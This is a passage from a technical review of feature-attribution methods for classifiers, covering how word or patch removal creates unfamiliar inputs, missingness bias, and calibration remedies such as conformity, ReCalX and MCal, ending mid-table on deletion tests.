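which is lowest at p = 0.6. Training therefore pushes confidence on a fragment towards the true probability of the label given the remaining words, which is how Covert and colleagues interpret u(S). This works because the words go missing at random, so the gaps reveal nothing about the label. Feng and colleagues' entropy training instead pushed the model towards an even split on its fragments, whatever evidence they contained.

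Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Changes ranged from a gain of 0.06 points on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to a loss of 1.46 on Evidence Inference, which covers clinical trial results. Accuracy on ablated texts rose by up to 22.9 points for BERT on SNLI. The differences between removal operations almost disappeared, although attention masks and zero vectors still differed by 2.2 points when 80% of the tokens were removed. This is good evidence that much of the earlier loss of accuracy on ablated texts came from the models' unfamiliarity with inputs such as zero vectors.

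Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of removal. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets, leaving half of each batch intact and masking a random share, from 0% to 100%, of every text in the other half. One check used fully masked texts, which give no information except their length. After ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa did worse on these than always guessing the most common class would, but after masked fine-tuning it did about as well. Masked fine-tuning didn't reduce accuracy on intact texts, but training took up to about twice as long, and some runs of the larger model were unstable on artificial reasoning tasks.

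Random masking in training might not prepare a model for an explanation method, which removes words selectively. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore masked the words that various explanations ranked highest and used a statistical test to compare the network's internal activations with those on randomly masked validation texts. The test can show that inputs are out-of-distribution but cannot prove that they aren't. Masked texts passed consistently only with masked fine-tuning, and even then there were exceptions on a few datasets at 100% masking.

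On these models, leave-one-out and a related search method found influential words more reliably than gradient methods did. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did not test whether masked fine-tuning had improved leave-one-out, because they consider their measure of faithfulness invalid for models without that fine-tuning.

### When better training gives worse scores

Counterfactual training often makes explanations look worse. Hase and colleagues used random search to find the few words that best preserve each SNLI prediction. The average sufficiency of these words, where lower is better, rose from −1.54 percentage points with ordinary training to 15.38 with counterfactual training. On average, the ordinary models were slightly more confident when given only these words than when given the full texts, while the counterfactually trained models were about 15 points less confident. Sufficiency changed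 much less on the other datasets, but the comprehensiveness of random search got worse on all six. It fell most on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, from 55.78 to 31.62.

Their explanation is that a model's confidence is easier to push close to 0 or 1 with kinds of input it wasn't trained on. They warn against preferring an ordinary model because it is "more easily explained" by these measures. The warning is sound, since "did" scored excellently on sufficiency in the question about Tesla.

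The worse scores do not prove that the explanations are better, though. Counterfactual training changes the model itself as well as how it reacts to missing words, and comprehensiveness would fall for any model that copes better with missing words. To show that the new explanations are more accurate, researchers would need to know which words the model used.

Training also doesn't fully match explanation, because the training fragments are random and the ones in a search are not. Training on the output of real explanation methods could require up to 1,000 times as many model runs. Hase and colleagues tried this only in limited ways, such as during the last pass through the data, and sometimes got scores similar to those of ordinary models.

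### How random search beat LIME

The same study gave each method about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Random search tries random sets of words of the required size and keeps the best. Parallel Local Search starts from ten random sets and repeatedly swaps a kept word for a removed one, accepting a swap only if the score improves. On SST-2 reviews short enough for an exhaustive search, Parallel Local Search reached a comprehensiveness of 56.28, where the best possible value was 56.29. On BoolQ, it beat random search by 17 points and LIME by almost 21.

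LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons across five datasets and both kinds of training. The largest gap was 21.5 points, on SNLI with ordinary training. A 25-word text has only 300 possible pairs of words to keep, so 1,000 random draws will usually include the best pair or one close to it. LIME instead estimates the average effect of each word and never checks whether its top words work well together. On comprehensiveness, LIME did better than random search in 7 of the 10 comparisons.

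Search also has an advantage because it optimises the measure used to evaluate it. With ordinary models, some of its success must come from finding fragments that make the model overconfident. But random search still beat LIME on SNLI after counterfactual training, by 15.38 to 27.08, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the whole gap.

De Cao and colleagues had objected in 2020 that this kind of search removes too much. They imagined a model that counts digits to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for a small set of digits that preserves the answer "more 8s" would return a single 8, although the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault, not the search, and that one should first define what it means for a model to use a feature and then search for features that fit the definition. This is a fair defence of searching, but in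 making it they concede that a set of words with perfect sufficiency may omit most of what the model used.

### Flatworms and crossword puzzles

Accuracy measures how much damage a removal operation does, but not whether the damage favours particular answers. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this with photographs and coined the term "missingness bias". They compared two image classifiers. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides filters across a complete grid of pixels, so they had to fill any gaps and used black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which treats a picture as a set of small square patches and can run without some of them.

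ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were blacked out. ViT-S still predicted "flatworm" or, at worst, "sea slug" when the same patches were dropped from its input. The pattern held across 10,000 images. ResNet-50's predictions were initially spread fairly evenly over the classes, but as more patches were blacked out, they became concentrated in a few, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was covered, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones.

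"Crossword puzzle" is a sensible guess for a picture full of black squares. Covering parts of the image with black squares added evidence as well as removing some, which violates the first of the four assumptions behind leave-one-out.

The comparison changes both the network and the removal operation. As a control, Jain and colleagues also gave ViT-S blacked-out images. ViT-S showed much less bias than ResNet-50, but more than when they dropped the patches, so both changes affect the bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast between ResNet-50 and transformers that discard patches.

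The results for BERT and RoBERTa cast doubt on Jain and colleagues' remark that words, unlike pixels, are easy to remove. Deleting a word renumbers all the words after it, whereas removing patches from a vision transformer's input leaves the position codes of the remaining patches unchanged. The closest equivalent to removing patches for text is attention masking, which did better than deletion.

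The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different colours for the missing regions. The top-ranked regions for different colours agreed hardly more than random explanations would. They then removed the regions ranked highest by each of four explanations: LIME for the same network, LIME for a copy with another random seed, LIME for the other kind of network, and random scores. All four changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't separate real explanations from random ones. The network's own explanation worked best for ViT-S, and also for ResNet-50 after they retrained it with half of the patches missing.

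### Measuring the bias

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after removal:

bias = Σ_k a_k log(a_k / c_k)

Here c_k is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class k, and a_k is the share after removing each feature with some fixed probability. The bias is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model classifies half of the intact reviews as positive but 80% of the ablated ones, the bias is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19, using natural logarithms.

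The formula can give a misleadingly low or high bias. If removal turns half of the positive predictions negative and an equal number of negative predictions positive, the shares stay the same and the bias is zero, even though many predictions have changed. A good model can also have a high bias. Suppose 60% of reviews are positive and a classifier gets them all right. On empty texts its best guess is always "positive", yet this guess gives a bias of log(1/0.6) = 0.51. The measure is therefore most informative when plenty of evidence remains after removal.

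In one example from Sridhar and colleagues, it clearly did. A classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but answered "healthy" when they covered other parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. They tested several remedies on scans, medical exam questions and tables of patient data. Using a different replacement gave inconsistent results. Built-in support for missing values, which ought to be ideal, made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets. Fine-tuning on ablated inputs brought it below 0.01 on all three, but left it at 0.17 and 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on two sets of exam questions. Practice with gaps is evidently not a complete cure. (Their own remedy, MCal, leaves both the inputs and the model alone and corrects the outputs.)

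### Removal in language models

Choosing how to remove words is harder with large language models. Most are autoregressive, which means they learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, and unlike BERT they aren't trained with a mask token. Researchers disagree about what to do. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses attention masking because deleting tokens would shift the positions of the rest and require tokenizing the text again. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and asserts that this introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) rejects mask tokens for autoregressive models because they lead to degenerate outputs.

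Basu and Chakraborty tested whether the removal method matters for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other texts. They then counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. An explanation had to do better than the random sets more than 55% of the time to count as at least weakly faithful.

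Switching between deleting words and filling the gaps they leave changed the verdict in 5 of 28 cases. The most extreme case was Llama 3.2 on a version of SNLI, where the explanation won 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with filled gaps. On long film reviews, the explanation usually won more often with filled gaps. For Llama 3.2, it won 71.3% of the time with deletion and 91.8% with filled gaps, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves it far shorter than its natural length.

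In these results, the choice of operation alone sometimes changed whether an explanation passed or failed, but the verdict stayed the same in 23 of the 28 cases. The median gap on short texts was 1.7 points. Neither operation should serve as the standard for the other. Basu and Chakraborty present filling as the more natural alternative, but their example, "gorgeous a seductive an", is no more like a film review than "gorgeous seductive" is.

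*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found less sensitivity to how words are removed. It ranked attribution methods by their effect on a language model's output, replacing the removed tokens first with zero vectors and then with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space. On the Llama and Qwen models, its own methods kept their ranking relative to the others. The two findings are compatible because zero vectors and padding are both placeholders that carry no content and preserve the text's length, while deletion shortens the text and filling adds new words.

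### Only removals the model was trained on

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn the concern about unfamiliar inputs into a requirement. They call an attribution faithful only if it satisfies two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input, to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the changes are "training-supported", which means that the model has trained on inputs altered in this way, or that its training explicitly prepared it for them.

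By this standard, zero vectors and arbitrary placeholders give invalid scores on most existing models, however accurately the scores record the change in output.

Their model, Steerling-8B, meets the second condition by design. It's a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text in which random tokens have been replaced by a mask token. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all, so the model learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position". It's hard to separate how much this approach lowers performance from the effects of other differences between models. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

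Deletion scores can be valid and still disagree with human judgement. Even if a model had trained on every fragment of "Funny, charming", its leave-one-out scores wouldn't show how much the two words matter together.

Steerling-8B's own input scores don't fully meet the standard either. They come from integrated gradients, computed along a path from the mask token's embedding to the word's. The points in between are blends of the two, which the model never saw in training because each position held either a mask or a word. Replacing the word with the mask, as leave-one-out does, would meet the standard better.

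For a model already in use, the requirement mostly helps an auditor identify which scores to distrust. Retraining would change the model, but Basu and Chakraborty argue that an audit should examine the model "as deployed". Counterfactual training avoids this conflict only if developers apply it before release, so that the model they explain is also the one people use.

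## Correcting or replacing the confidence score

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and change only the number used to calculate the importance scores. Wallace and colleagues replace confidence with conformity, the share of similar training examples that have the predicted class. ReCalX, from Decker and colleagues, keeps confidence but rescales it according to how much of the input is missing. MCal, from Sridhar and colleagues, adjusts the logits of ablated inputs so that predictions stop shifting towards particular classes.

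### Asking the neighbours

Conformity comes from deep k-nearest neighbours, a technique that Papernot and McDaniel had proposed for image classifiers in 2018. It changes how a trained network makes predictions:

1. Run every training example through the network. At each layer, save the representation (the list of numbers the layer produces) along with the class the network predicts.
2. Run the new text through the network, and at each layer find the k training examples with the most similar representations. Wallace and colleagues use k = 75 and report that other values give similar results.
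3. Predict the class that is most common among these neighbours. The share of neighbours in that class is the conformity.

If n_l(y) of the 75 neighbours at layer l belong to class y, and the network has L layers, the conformity is

c(y | x) = [n_1(y) + … + n_L(y)] / 75L

The importance score of word i is then c(y | x) − c(y | x without i), which is the leave-one-out formula with conformity in place of confidence.

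For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues used a recurrent network with five layers, so each text has 375 neighbours. Suppose 360 of the neighbours of "Diane Lane shines in unfaithful" are positive, but only 225 are positive after "shines" is deleted. Conformity falls from 0.96 to 0.60, so "shines" scores 0.36.

The new decision rule changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points across five datasets and two network designs. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 81.0%.

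Wallace and colleagues expected conformity to be more trustworthy than confidence because a text gets a high value only if the training data support the prediction at every layer. Evidence from image classifiers suggested that this makes the measure robust. But every input has 75 nearest neighbours at each layer, however far away they are. A meaningless fragment could be far from all the training data and still have a conformity of 1 if its nearest neighbours all happened to be positive. Wallace and colleagues didn't report the conformity of fragments like "did", which had exposed the problem with confidence. They also left it to future work to test whether the robustness found in images carries over to explanations.

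### Fewer highlighted words

Most of their comparisons used SST, the collection of short film reviews. They divided each word's score by the total for the sentence and counted a word as highlighted if the result was at least 0.05 or at most −0.05. By this rule, the invented leave-one-out scores for the Diane Lane review would highlight "Lane", "shines" and "unfaithful".

The test reviews had 20.23 words on average. Ordinary leave-one-out highlighted an average of 5.79 of them, the gradient shortcut 5.32 and conformity leave-one-out 3.65. In the Diane Lane review, conformity leave-one-out gave no importance to "unfaithful". In "an intelligent fiction about learning through cultural clash", it did not highlight "fiction" or "clash", although the other two methods did.

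Part of the reason is that conformity changes in steps. If all 375 neighbours are positive before and after a deletion, the deleted word scores exactly zero, even if the softmax confidence has dropped from 0.99 to 0.93. Small effects therefore disappear, which is useful if they are noise. But a short list of words isn't necessarily correct, since a method that put all the importance on one random word would produce an even shorter list.

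The same steps make the method fail on redundant text, where deleting one compliment leaves enough others to keep the neighbours positive. Ordinary leave-one-out still measures the small fall in confidence from each deletion. Wallace and colleagues say their method has higher precision and slightly lower recall, so the words it highlights are more often relevant, but it misses slightly more of the relevant ones.

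### "Terribly" as praise

In the review "Schweiger is talented and terribly charismatic", ordinary leave-one-out gave "terribly" a negative score, although the word strengthens a compliment here. To test this more widely, Wallace and colleagues took positive reviews containing "great", replaced it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front. They then ranked the words in each of the 66 resulting examples from most negative to most positive.

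| Method | Average rank of "terribly" (1 = most negative) |
|---|---|
| Gradient shortcut | 1.1 |
| Ordinary leave-one-out | 1.68 |
| Conformity leave-one-out | 7.9 |

The two older methods nearly always treated "terribly" as the strongest evidence against the prediction. The conformity ranking looks much more sensible, but that doesn't show that it is more faithful to the classifier. A rank of 1.68 means that deleting "terribly" usually raised the classifier's confidence more than deleting almost any other word. If the classifier does count the word as negative, the older methods' score correctly exposes a flaw in the classifier. Feng and colleagues had defended leave-one-out in the same way when it found "Broncos" unimportant.

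One could reply that ranks don't show how large an effect is, and Wallace and colleagues observe that deleting such words changes confidence only slightly. The network may represent "terribly charismatic" as praise, which the neighbours reflect, while the softmax output retains a small effect of "terribly" on its own. Deciding between these readings would require knowing what the network does with the phrase, which can't be determined from the ranks.

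The paper's abstract states that its explanations "better align with human perception than baseline methods". This may well be right, but the study used no annotators and didn't measure human agreement. The claim is based on the researchers' own inspection of coloured sentences, the count of highlighted words and the "terribly" test, and they describe their evaluation as mainly qualitative.

### Words that give away an SNLI label

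A further experiment came closer to testing what the model had learned. Other researchers had already listed words in SNLI hypotheses that give away the label because of how crowd workers wrote them. "Nobody", for instance, is a strong sign of a contradiction. Wallace and colleagues took the top five such words for each class and averaged their importance ranks over the validation hypotheses that contained them. These are six of the fifteen:

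| Word | Label it gives away | Conformity rank (1 = most important) | Ordinary leave-one-out rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| outside | entailment | 4.08 | 4.80 |
| animal | entailment | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| tall | neutral | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| competition | neutral | 2.33 | 5.56 |
| nobody | contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| no | contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 words higher than ordinary leave-one-out did and tied on "nobody". The mean rank was 2.1 with conformity and 3.7 with ordinary leave-one-out.

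One example shows how this could help a developer. The premise describes a man in a blue shirt, and the hypothesis says his shirt is black. The model wrongly predicted entailment, and conformity leave-one-out attributed this to the word "wearing" rather than to the colour. The model had probably learned to associate "wearing" with entailment.

This is better evidence than the count of highlighted words, because we have independent reason to think that a model trained on SNLI would use these words. But it isn't proof. A word can predict the label in the dataset even if this network doesn't rely on it, and a measure that counts the labels of training examples may be especially sensitive to words that are associated with one label. The method also requires a classifier that represents each text as a list of fixed length, so it wouldn't work for models that pick out an answer in a paragraph,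 which is the task where "did" was enough.

### A temperature for each amount of deletion

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, develop ReCalX from the observation that a model's overconfidence changes as features go missing. Ordinary temperature scaling fits one temperature on intact inputs. ReCalX fits several on ablated ones:

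1. Divide the possible shares of missing features into equal ranges, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on up to 100%.
2. For each range, take 200 labelled examples and make 10 damaged copies of each, with random features missing.
3. Find the temperature that minimises the average negative log-probability of the correct labels on these 2,000 copies.
4. When explaining a prediction, divide the logits of every ablated input by the temperature for its range.

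Suppose a two-class model is given a 20-word review, and the logit for its predicted class is 3 higher than the logit for the other class. With only one word left, the gap is still 2.5. The raw confidences are 0.95 and 0.92, so that one word has a sufficiency of 0.03, which makes it look like an excellent explanation. If ReCalX sets the temperature to 1.2 for nearly intact reviews and 3 for nearly empty ones, the confidences become 0.92 and 0.70, and the sufficiency rises to 0.23.

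This corrects average overconfidence on one-word fragments but can't distinguish a good fragment from a bad one of the same length. If "shines" and "in" both leave a gap of 2.5, both get a confidence of 0.70, although only "shines" describes the film.

Decker and colleagues measured calibration error at different levels of deletion on at least 5,000 new examples per dataset. The table gives the largest error at any level, where zero means perfect calibration. DenseNet is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, and SigLIP classifies images by matching them to descriptions. The last two rows are for simpler networks that classify tabular data, with missing values replaced by averages.

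| Model or dataset | How features go missing | No correction | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | black pixels | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| ViT | blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-50 | black pixels | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet | black pixels | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| SigLIP | black pixels | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| Electricity | average values | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.016 |
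| Credit | average values | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |

Ordinary temperature scaling raised the maximum error for the vision transformer, ViT, with both kinds of removal, and in seven of eight tests on tables. This is probably because these models are slightly underconfident on intact inputs, so the fitted temperature is below 1 and makes every prediction more extreme. The models are already overconfident on damaged inputs, so this adjustment makes them more so. ReCalX lowered the maximum error in every case, though by only 7% in one test on tables.

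Overconfidence didn't always grow with the amount deleted. ResNet-50 was most overconfident with few pixels missing, so a simple rule that always lowers confidence more for inputs with more pixels missing couldn't replace ReCalX.

### Better explanations, or better probabilities?

ReCalX optimises for low calibration error, so achieving it doesn't show that the explanations improve. Decker and colleagues used two further tests to check whether they do.

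On the tabular data, they averaged Shapley values over 1,000 examples to rank the features by overall importance, removed the top features and trained new networks on the rest. If the ranking is good, the new networks should do badly. On the electricity data, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one. Wherever the two rankings differed, the ReCalX ranking caused the larger loss. ReCalX is therefore better at finding features that are informative about the label. This is weaker evidence about which features the original network used, because the loss was measured on new networks.

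For images, they made tiny changes to 200 photographs and measured how far the explanations moved. ReCalX made the explanations more stable in all 48 comparisons, which covered four models, three explanation methods, two kinds of removal and two ways of measuring stability. Some gains were large and others negligible. On DenseNet with black pixels, KernelSHAP's greatest instability fell from 2.65 to 1.54, while the corresponding figure for removing one feature at a time fell from 0.777 to 0.776. More stable scores aren't necessarily more accurate, but the results show that some of the instability came from miscalibration.

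In the workshop paper that first presented ReCalX, Decker and colleagues compared explanations of photographs with the regions people had marked as important. ReCalX raised the rank correlation for Shapley values from 0.164 to 0.240 for DenseNet and from 0.126 to 0.172 for ViT. The gains for LIME were smaller, such as from 0.193 to 0.210 for DenseNet. The relative increases are substantial, but the correlations are still low, and agreement with people measures only plausibility.

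None of these experiments used text. The workshop paper left natural language for future work, and the longer paper reported experiments on tables and photographs. There is good evidence that overconfidence varies with the amount deleted, but none yet that correcting for it improves word scores.

For leave-one-out on two-class reviews, ReCalX can't change the order of the scores. With ten ranges and a text of more than ten words, it can't change their signs either, because the intact text gets the same temperature as the texts with a word deleted. ReCalX could still change the order or signs of scores for methods that delete many words at once, such as LIME and Shapley values, and for tasks with more than two classes.

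### Correcting a drift towards one class

A temperature makes a model more or less sure of its answer but never changes the answer. It therefore can't help a classifier that starts answering "healthy" when parts of a brain scan go missing. Sridhar and colleagues designed MCal for this. It replaces the logits z with

z′ = Wz + b

where W is a square table of weights with one row and column per class, and b has one constant per class. With four possible answers, that makes 16 + 4 = 20 numbers to fit, compared with eight billion in the language model they tested. In a case they use to illustrate the idea, the raw output for a damaged scan is 70% healthy and 30% tumour, and MCal changes it to 40% and 60%.

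They fit W and b on pairs of intact and ablated inputs. The loss is the negative log-probability that the corrected output for the ablated input assigns to the class the model predicted for the intact one, so the fit does not use the correct labels. They recommend fitting a separate W and b for each fraction of missing features, because the drift usually changes with the amount of deletion. Each fit took at most five seconds in their timing tests.

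For text, they used Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". These are the values of missingness bias, where lower is better, that Sridhar and colleagues gave in the version submitted for review:

| Remedy | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting words instead of replacing them | 0.150 | 0.259 |
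| Attention masking | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Fine-tuning on ablated questions | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.157 | 0.781 |
| Platt scaling (a factor and a constant for each class) | 0.095 | 0.113 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

MCal did far better than any other method on both. Across all eight datasets, which also included scans and patient records, only fine-tuning beat it, and only on one set of brain scans.

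Missingness bias depends only on which classes the model predicts, and a positive temperature never changes a prediction, so the temperature row should show the same bias as no remedy. It does on the three sets of patient records. The small difference on MedQA could come from which words happened to be missing, but 0.781 on MedMCQA is most likely an error. This comparison also does not test ReCalX, because ReCalX would leave missingness bias unchanged however well it corrected confidence.

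It's surprising that 20 numbers outperform fine-tuning a whole model. Sridhar and colleagues suspect this is because MCal had a separate correction for each amount of deletion, while the fine-tuned model had to handle all of them. With a single correction for all amounts, MCal usually did worse than fine-tuning. They conclude that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the model's output. That seems a fair description of the drift in these models, but a correction that uses only the logits can't recover evidence that the network lost before producing them.

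### What MCal's probabilities mean

Because of its training target, MCal's confidence estimates how likely the model is to choose the same answer when it sees the full text, not how likely that answer is to be correct. Suppose that, among all damaged questions that produce about the same logits, the model had chosen answer B in 70% of cases when it saw the full question. MCal will then give B a probability of about 0.7, as far as a linear map allows, whether or not B is correct.

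When no words are missing, the target is the class with the largest logit, so multiplying the logits by a larger number always improves the fit. There is no best finite solution, and training pushes confidence on intact inputs towards 1 for as long as it runs. Sridhar and colleagues prove that their objective is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, but a convex objective need not have a minimum at all. A model that is right 60% of the time could end up nearly certain of every answer it gives to an intact question. MCal's objective would still count this as correct, because it measures agreement with the model's own answer on the intact input.

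The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weak. On brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest had better sufficiency after correction. But MCal is trained to make the output for a fragment match the prediction for the intact input, so sufficiency should improve for almost any set of features, even a badly chosen one. Sridhar and colleagues compared the corrected model only with the uncorrected one. A comparison with random rankings would show how much of the gain came from choosing better features.

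Sridhar and colleagues also report lower "sensitivity", their name for comprehensiveness. They take a low value as a sign of a robust model, while DeYoung and colleagues take a high value as a sign of a good explanation. Both readings are reasonable for their purposes, but the lower value isn't evidence that the explanations are good.

For language, Sridhar and colleagues show how correction changes LIME scores on selected MedQA questions with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one question about chemotherapy drugs, correction raised the score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs, and lowered that of "suprapubic", which only gives the location of the pain. They call this change potentially meaningful and ask for medical experts to check it.

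### Why calibration failed in 2018 and helped in 2025

Wallace and colleagues had also tried temperature scaling and found that the leave-one-out explanations looked much the same. They argued that calibration is insufficient because it lowers confidence on both intact and ablated texts. Decker and colleagues found that calibration improved explanations, as had Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) in *Calibrate to Interpret*.

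The 2018 experiment was sound, but it couldn't have shown a better ranking, because SST has two classes and a single temperature can't reorder leave-one-out scores on a two-class task.

Scafarto and colleagues worked with photographs in 100 or more classes, where even one temperature can change the order. They blurred the most important pixels first and measured how fast the predicted class's score fell, rescaling every curve to start at 1. Calibration helped most with Meaningful Perturbation and RISE, which use only the model's outputs. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a mask that destroys the prediction, and RISE averages over thousands of random masks. Random rankings gave similar curves before and after calibration, so the gain didn't come merely from the change of scale.

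Calibration hardly changed the two gradient-based methods in the main experiments. Scafarto and colleagues disclose that they left out three other methods that calibration had affected little in early trials, so the published results overstate how often it makes a difference.

Dirichlet calibration, which like MCal applies a linear map, had a greater effect than temperature scaling even where the two reduced calibration error about equally. Scafarto and colleagues attribute this to the fact that Dirichlet calibration can change the predicted class. If they are right, some of the benefit came from changing the model's decisions rather than from better-calibrated confidence.

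The 2018 and 2025 studies agree more than they conflict about ordinary temperature scaling. Wallace and colleagues objected that a single temperature treats all inputs alike, and Decker and colleagues found that it often makes calibration on ablated inputs worse. ReCalX partly addresses the objection, because its temperature depends on how much of the input is missing but not on which parts.

Which side of the dispute is right therefore depends mostly on the method, task and measure. Calibration can improve explanations that combine many amounts of deletion or involve many classes. None of these studies tested LIME or Shapley values on a text classifier with and without ReCalX, and we would learn much more about word scores from that experiment than from another test on photographs.

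### Which model do the corrected scores explain?

Each repair produces scores for something slightly different from the original classifier.

| | Conformity | ReCalX | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on | stored training examples | correct labels of damaged examples | the model's own predictions on intact examples |
| Access needed | every layer | logits | logits |
| Can the predicted class change? | yes | no | yes |
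| Tests on text | sentiment and SNLI | none reported | medical exam questions |

Conformity changes the most, because the neighbours make the prediction. On SST the recurrent network was right on 86.7% of reviews with softmax and 86.6% with neighbours, but the two versions could still disagree on up to 26.7% of reviews (13.3% + 13.4%) if they made their mistakes on entirely different ones. The real figure is probably far lower, but Wallace and colleagues don't give it. Conformity leave-one-out is an ordinary deletion score for the neighbour version, so someone who deploys the softmax version gets an explanation of a closely related model instead of the one in use.

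Decker and colleagues are more careful and require a correction to be information-preserving, meaning that for every set of remaining features, the corrected output has the same mutual information with the label as the raw output. Temperature scaling satisfies this because anyone who knows the temperature can undo it. It also leaves the order of the classes unchanged for every input.

That is enough if only the predicted class matters, but not if someone acts on the probability itself. For example, a bank might refuse loans when the model's raw probability of default exceeds 0.8. It would refuse an applicant at 0.83, but a temperature of 1.4 would lower that probability to 0.76, and the applicant would get the loan. Scores from the corrected model would explain the 0.76, which the bank never used.

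MCal can change the order of leave-one-out scores even with two classes, because it can weight the two logits separately. Suppose deleting word A leaves logits of 5 for positive and 3 for negative, while deleting word B leaves 2 and 1. The gaps are 2 and 1, so B is more important. If the fitted map doubles the negative logit, the gaps become −1 and 0, and A is more important.

Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they intend people to use the corrected version. They found that its accuracy stayed comparable or improved, but they note that wrong predictions on intact inputs can distort the correction. Training towards the model's own predictions has the advantage of adding no outside information about the right answers, so the corrected output on a fragment stays tied to what this model would have predicted for the whole input.

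Whether to remove the drift depends, as with truncated messages, on what the deployed model will receive. If every scan is complete, a "healthy" output caused by black squares is a nuisance and should be corrected, as MCal does. A hospital that sometimes receives incomplete scans needs to know about the drift. An auditor can serve both purposes by publishing raw and corrected scores together. This takes no further runs of the model, because ReCalX and MCal work on logits that the explanation method has already computed. Comparing the scores also shows which words are important because of the correction.

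## Testing explanations by deletion, retraining and planted clues

Someone who scores a review with leave-one-out, LIME and a corrected version of each gets several explanations of the same prediction and has to choose one. The usual tests, such as comprehensiveness, favour explanation methods that also work by deleting words. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reversed the ranking of two explanation methods just by changing how the test removed words.

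### Averaging over BERT's guesses

One of the two methods was leave-one-out. The other was input marginalisation, from Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, who wanted to avoid the unnatural text that other removal operations produce. It masks a word, takes BERT's guesses at what the word might be, runs the classifier on the text with each guess filled in, and averages the outputs:

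m_i = Σ_w q(w | x without i) × f(y | x with w in place of word i)

Here q is the probability BERT gives to the substitute w. The score is a difference in log-odds:

log₂[f(y | x) / (1 − f(y | x))] − log₂[m_i / (1 − m_i)]

Suppose BERT fills the gap left by "shines" in the Diane Lane review with "stars" (probability 0.5), "fails" (0.3) or "shines" (0.2), and the classifier gives these versions probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.90 of being positive. The weighted average is 0.61. The full review gets 0.90, so the score for "shines" is the difference in base-2 log-odds, 3.17 − 0.65 = 2.52.

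However, the substitutes usually include the original word. In one SNLI example, the premise describes people preparing hot air balloons for takeoff. BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the average is almost identical to the original output, however much the classifier relies on the word. Pham and colleagues randomized the weights in the classifier's last layer three times, and the score of "hot" stayed near zero each time. Conditional removal had the same effect in Janzing and colleagues' two-feature example, where the feature that determined the output got no leave-one-out credit.

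BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% of words in film reviews, 59% in SNLI and 65% in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset with much longer texts. BERT gave these correct guesses an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86, so Pham and colleagues put an upper limit of about 0.19 on such a word's score. But that limit applies to differences in probability, and input marginalisation uses log-odds. If the classifier's confidence is 0.99, the score can still reach 4.6 when BERT is 81% sure of the word, but it can't exceed 0.04 when BERT is 99.97% sure. The flaw is therefore severe for words like "hot" but less general than the 0.19 limit suggests.

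Leaving the original word out of the average wouldn't help much. For "hot", the only substitutes left would be words to which BERT assigns almost no probability, so the text would be unnatural again.

### How the winner changed

Pham and colleagues ran two versions of the deletion test on classifiers built from BERT. One version deletes each word, and the other replaces it with BERT's most likely guess. Both work through the words one at a time, in order of importance, until 20% of the text has been deleted or replaced, and measure the area under the curve of the model's confidence. The area is smaller when confidence falls faster, so a smaller area indicates a better explanation.

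| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | deletion | 0.4732 | **0.4241** |
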